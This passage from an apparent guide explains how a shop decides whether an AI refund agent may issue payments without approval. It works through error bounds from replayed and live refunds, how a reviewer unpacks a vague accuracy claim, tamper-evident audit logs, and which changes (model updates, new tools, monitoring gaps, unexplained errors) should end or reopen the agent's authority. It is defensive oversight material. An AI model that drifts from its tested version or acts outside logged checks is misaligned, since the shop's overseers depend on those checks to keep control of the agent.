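The domestic part just passes. Its bound of 2.0 percent comes from the 150 replayed requests, since only those came from the second business. The 480 live refunds support a narrower assumption, that the agent's payments go through correctly. With at most 25 refunds a day, a week's delay in checking and a loss of at most $200 each, the expected loss before anyone finds an error is no more than

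25 × 7 × 2% × $200 = $700.

It helps to label each piece of evidence with the setting it came from. Zhao and colleagues use five grades: an untested concept, a benchmark, a replay of real past cases, a deployment or user study, and a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. They apply each grade only to the component evaluated. The shop's 150 cases are a replay, so they show what the agent would have proposed. The payment provider's years of reliable service don't raise that evidence's grade.

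Moss's dissent doesn't affect this decision, because cross-border refunds still need approval, but it will matter when someone asks to drop that requirement. A later record might contain 149 clean cross-border refunds, enough to put the upper bound on the error rate below 2 percent, while the agent still gives up on a third of the cases. Because of the dissent, the next owner would know to ask whether staff will keep handling those cases.

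### A weak record of the same facts

Now suppose that the owner had written this instead:

> The agent has handled more than 500 refunds in 2026 with 100 percent accuracy, for domestic and international customers. Its record is representative of our refund operations, and we approve it for the second business. (Operations team)

Someone could defend every word of the first sentence, so a reviewer has to ask for the figures behind each phrase:

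- **"More than 500 refunds."** The reviewer asks how many cases reached the agent and what happened to each. The answer is 523, including the 8 test orders and the 15 cases that staff had to finish.
- **"100 percent accuracy."** The reviewer asks who judged the outcomes, then has someone work out 100 random refunds again. If 3 percent were in fact wrong, this check would find at least one error about 95 percent of the time.
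- **"Domestic and international."** A count by currency shows 20 cross-border refunds and none in yen.
- **"Representative."** The reviewer asks for a sample of the second business's requests and finds that nobody took one.

The reviewer also compares the refund dates with the list of software updates. If the shop changed the model in May, part of the record is about a different agent. Because the text includes no person's name or end date, nobody in particular has to reconsider the decision.

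*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. Suppose an employee must approve every refund before payment, but the log stores only the payment. The reviewer should mark compliance as undecidable rather than assume the agent complied because the log contains no violations.

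Nian and colleagues also rank how well a log resists later alteration. At the lowest level, anyone can change an entry without detection, as in an ordinary spreadsheet. The next level prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Above that, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, so if someone changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. At the top level, signatures let outsiders verify the log themselves. In their test, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is rarely a reason to go without such a log. But even a secure log can contain entries that were false when they were written.

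### What ends a grant and which evidence survives

Shajari proposes recording which claims depend on which parts of the system, so that a change reopens only the claims it could affect. He distinguishes changes that could alter the agent's authority from those that do alter it after someone has re-evaluated the evidence. For the shop, the dependencies would look like this:

| Change | Evidence that still counts | What needs a new test |
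|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Past requests with their correct answers, the target mix, tests of the payment function | The agent's error rate |
| New tool | Results for steps that the tool can't affect | Whether the agent uses the tool, and with what effect |
| New payment provider | Results on what the agent decides to pay | Whether the right sum arrives |
| Changed mix of cases | The counts for each condition | The weighted bound, and any condition without past cases |
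| Unexplained error | All the counts, with the error added | The list of conditions and the assumptions |
| Lost monitoring | Everything from before the gap | The operations during the gap |

When the agent's model changes, the shop can reuse the 650 requests whose right answers it has already paid someone to work out, because those answers don't depend on the agent. It can run the new version on them in a day. If a programmer has used these requests to improve the new version, the shop needs fresh ones for the final count.

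A direct comparison of the two versions can save much of the judging. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where they differ.

Suppose that by November the agent has paid 600 domestic refunds for the second business and the weekly checks have found no errors. With 97.5 percent confidence, its error rate is at most 0.61 percent. The shop then runs the old and new versions on 5,000 random requests from the same business, and they propose the same payment every time. Again with 97.5 percent confidence, the versions differ on at most 0.07 percent of cases. The new version's error rate is therefore at most about 0.7 percent. Nobody had to work out the right answer to any of the 5,000 requests. If the versions had differed on a dozen, an employee could have looked at only those to see what had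 changed.

This works only if the shop still has the old version and knows when the model changes. DO-178B warns that uncontrolled changes to a program may invalidate its service history. An outside supplier that updates a model without notice creates the same problem, so the shop should use a fixed version or regularly test the model on a set of judged cases. Shajari lists changes to an agent's memory and learned skills among those that may affect its authority. An agent that adds to its own notes every day can gradually become different from the version in the record, even if nobody installs an update.

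When an agent gets a new tool, the owner can replay old requests with the tool available in test mode and count how often the agent calls it. If the agent never calls it in 1,000 refunds, it probably uses the tool in at most 0.3 percent of such cases. A tool that permits a new kind of action also needs its own request for authority, even if the agent never called it in the replay.

If the mix of cases changes, the owner can recalculate the bound with the new proportions, except for conditions without past cases. For example, if the second business starts selling gift cards, the agent should pass those refunds to staff until someone has tested the agent on them.

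**An unexplained error.** If an employee discovers that one of the 150 replayed refunds was wrong, the bound rises from 2.0 to 3.1 percent and the grant no longer meets the owner's limit. If nobody can explain the error, its cause may be a condition missing from the list, and the calculation for each currency may then be wrong too. The owner should require approval again while someone looks for the cause, then search the log for other cases that share it.

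After a fix, the agent's record needs a new count. Ferrell and Ferrell also point out that old safety problems that remain open matter in the new environment if it resembles the old one. If the environments differ, those problems may not apply, but the developer can no longer rely on the agent's history either.

If the log fails for ten days, the agent may have worked as well as before, but the shop can't count the 250 refunds from those days as correct. It may be able to reconstruct them from the payment provider's statement and the original orders. An employee should approve each refund until monitoring works again, because the weekly check was one of the conditions for giving the agent authority.

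Ending a grant must also stop actions that were approved but not yet carried out. Shajari's system gives each state of an agent's authority a number. In his example, the system authorises a trading order under number 41 and queues it. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and the number becomes 42, so the system rejects the old order when it is due to execute. At the shop, a refund that the agent issued on Saturday might still be waiting on Monday, after the grant expired on Sunday. The payment function should check the grant again before it sends the money.

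An expiry date ends the agent's authority even if nobody has noticed a change in conditions. If the agent works at its limit until December, the shop will have about 2,000 checked refunds that the agent issued in real operation without prior approval, one of the conditions untested in September. If all of them are correct, the bound will fall to 0.15 percent. A named person should make any renewal as a new decision and cite those refunds, because the 150 replayed cases will by then be more than a year old.
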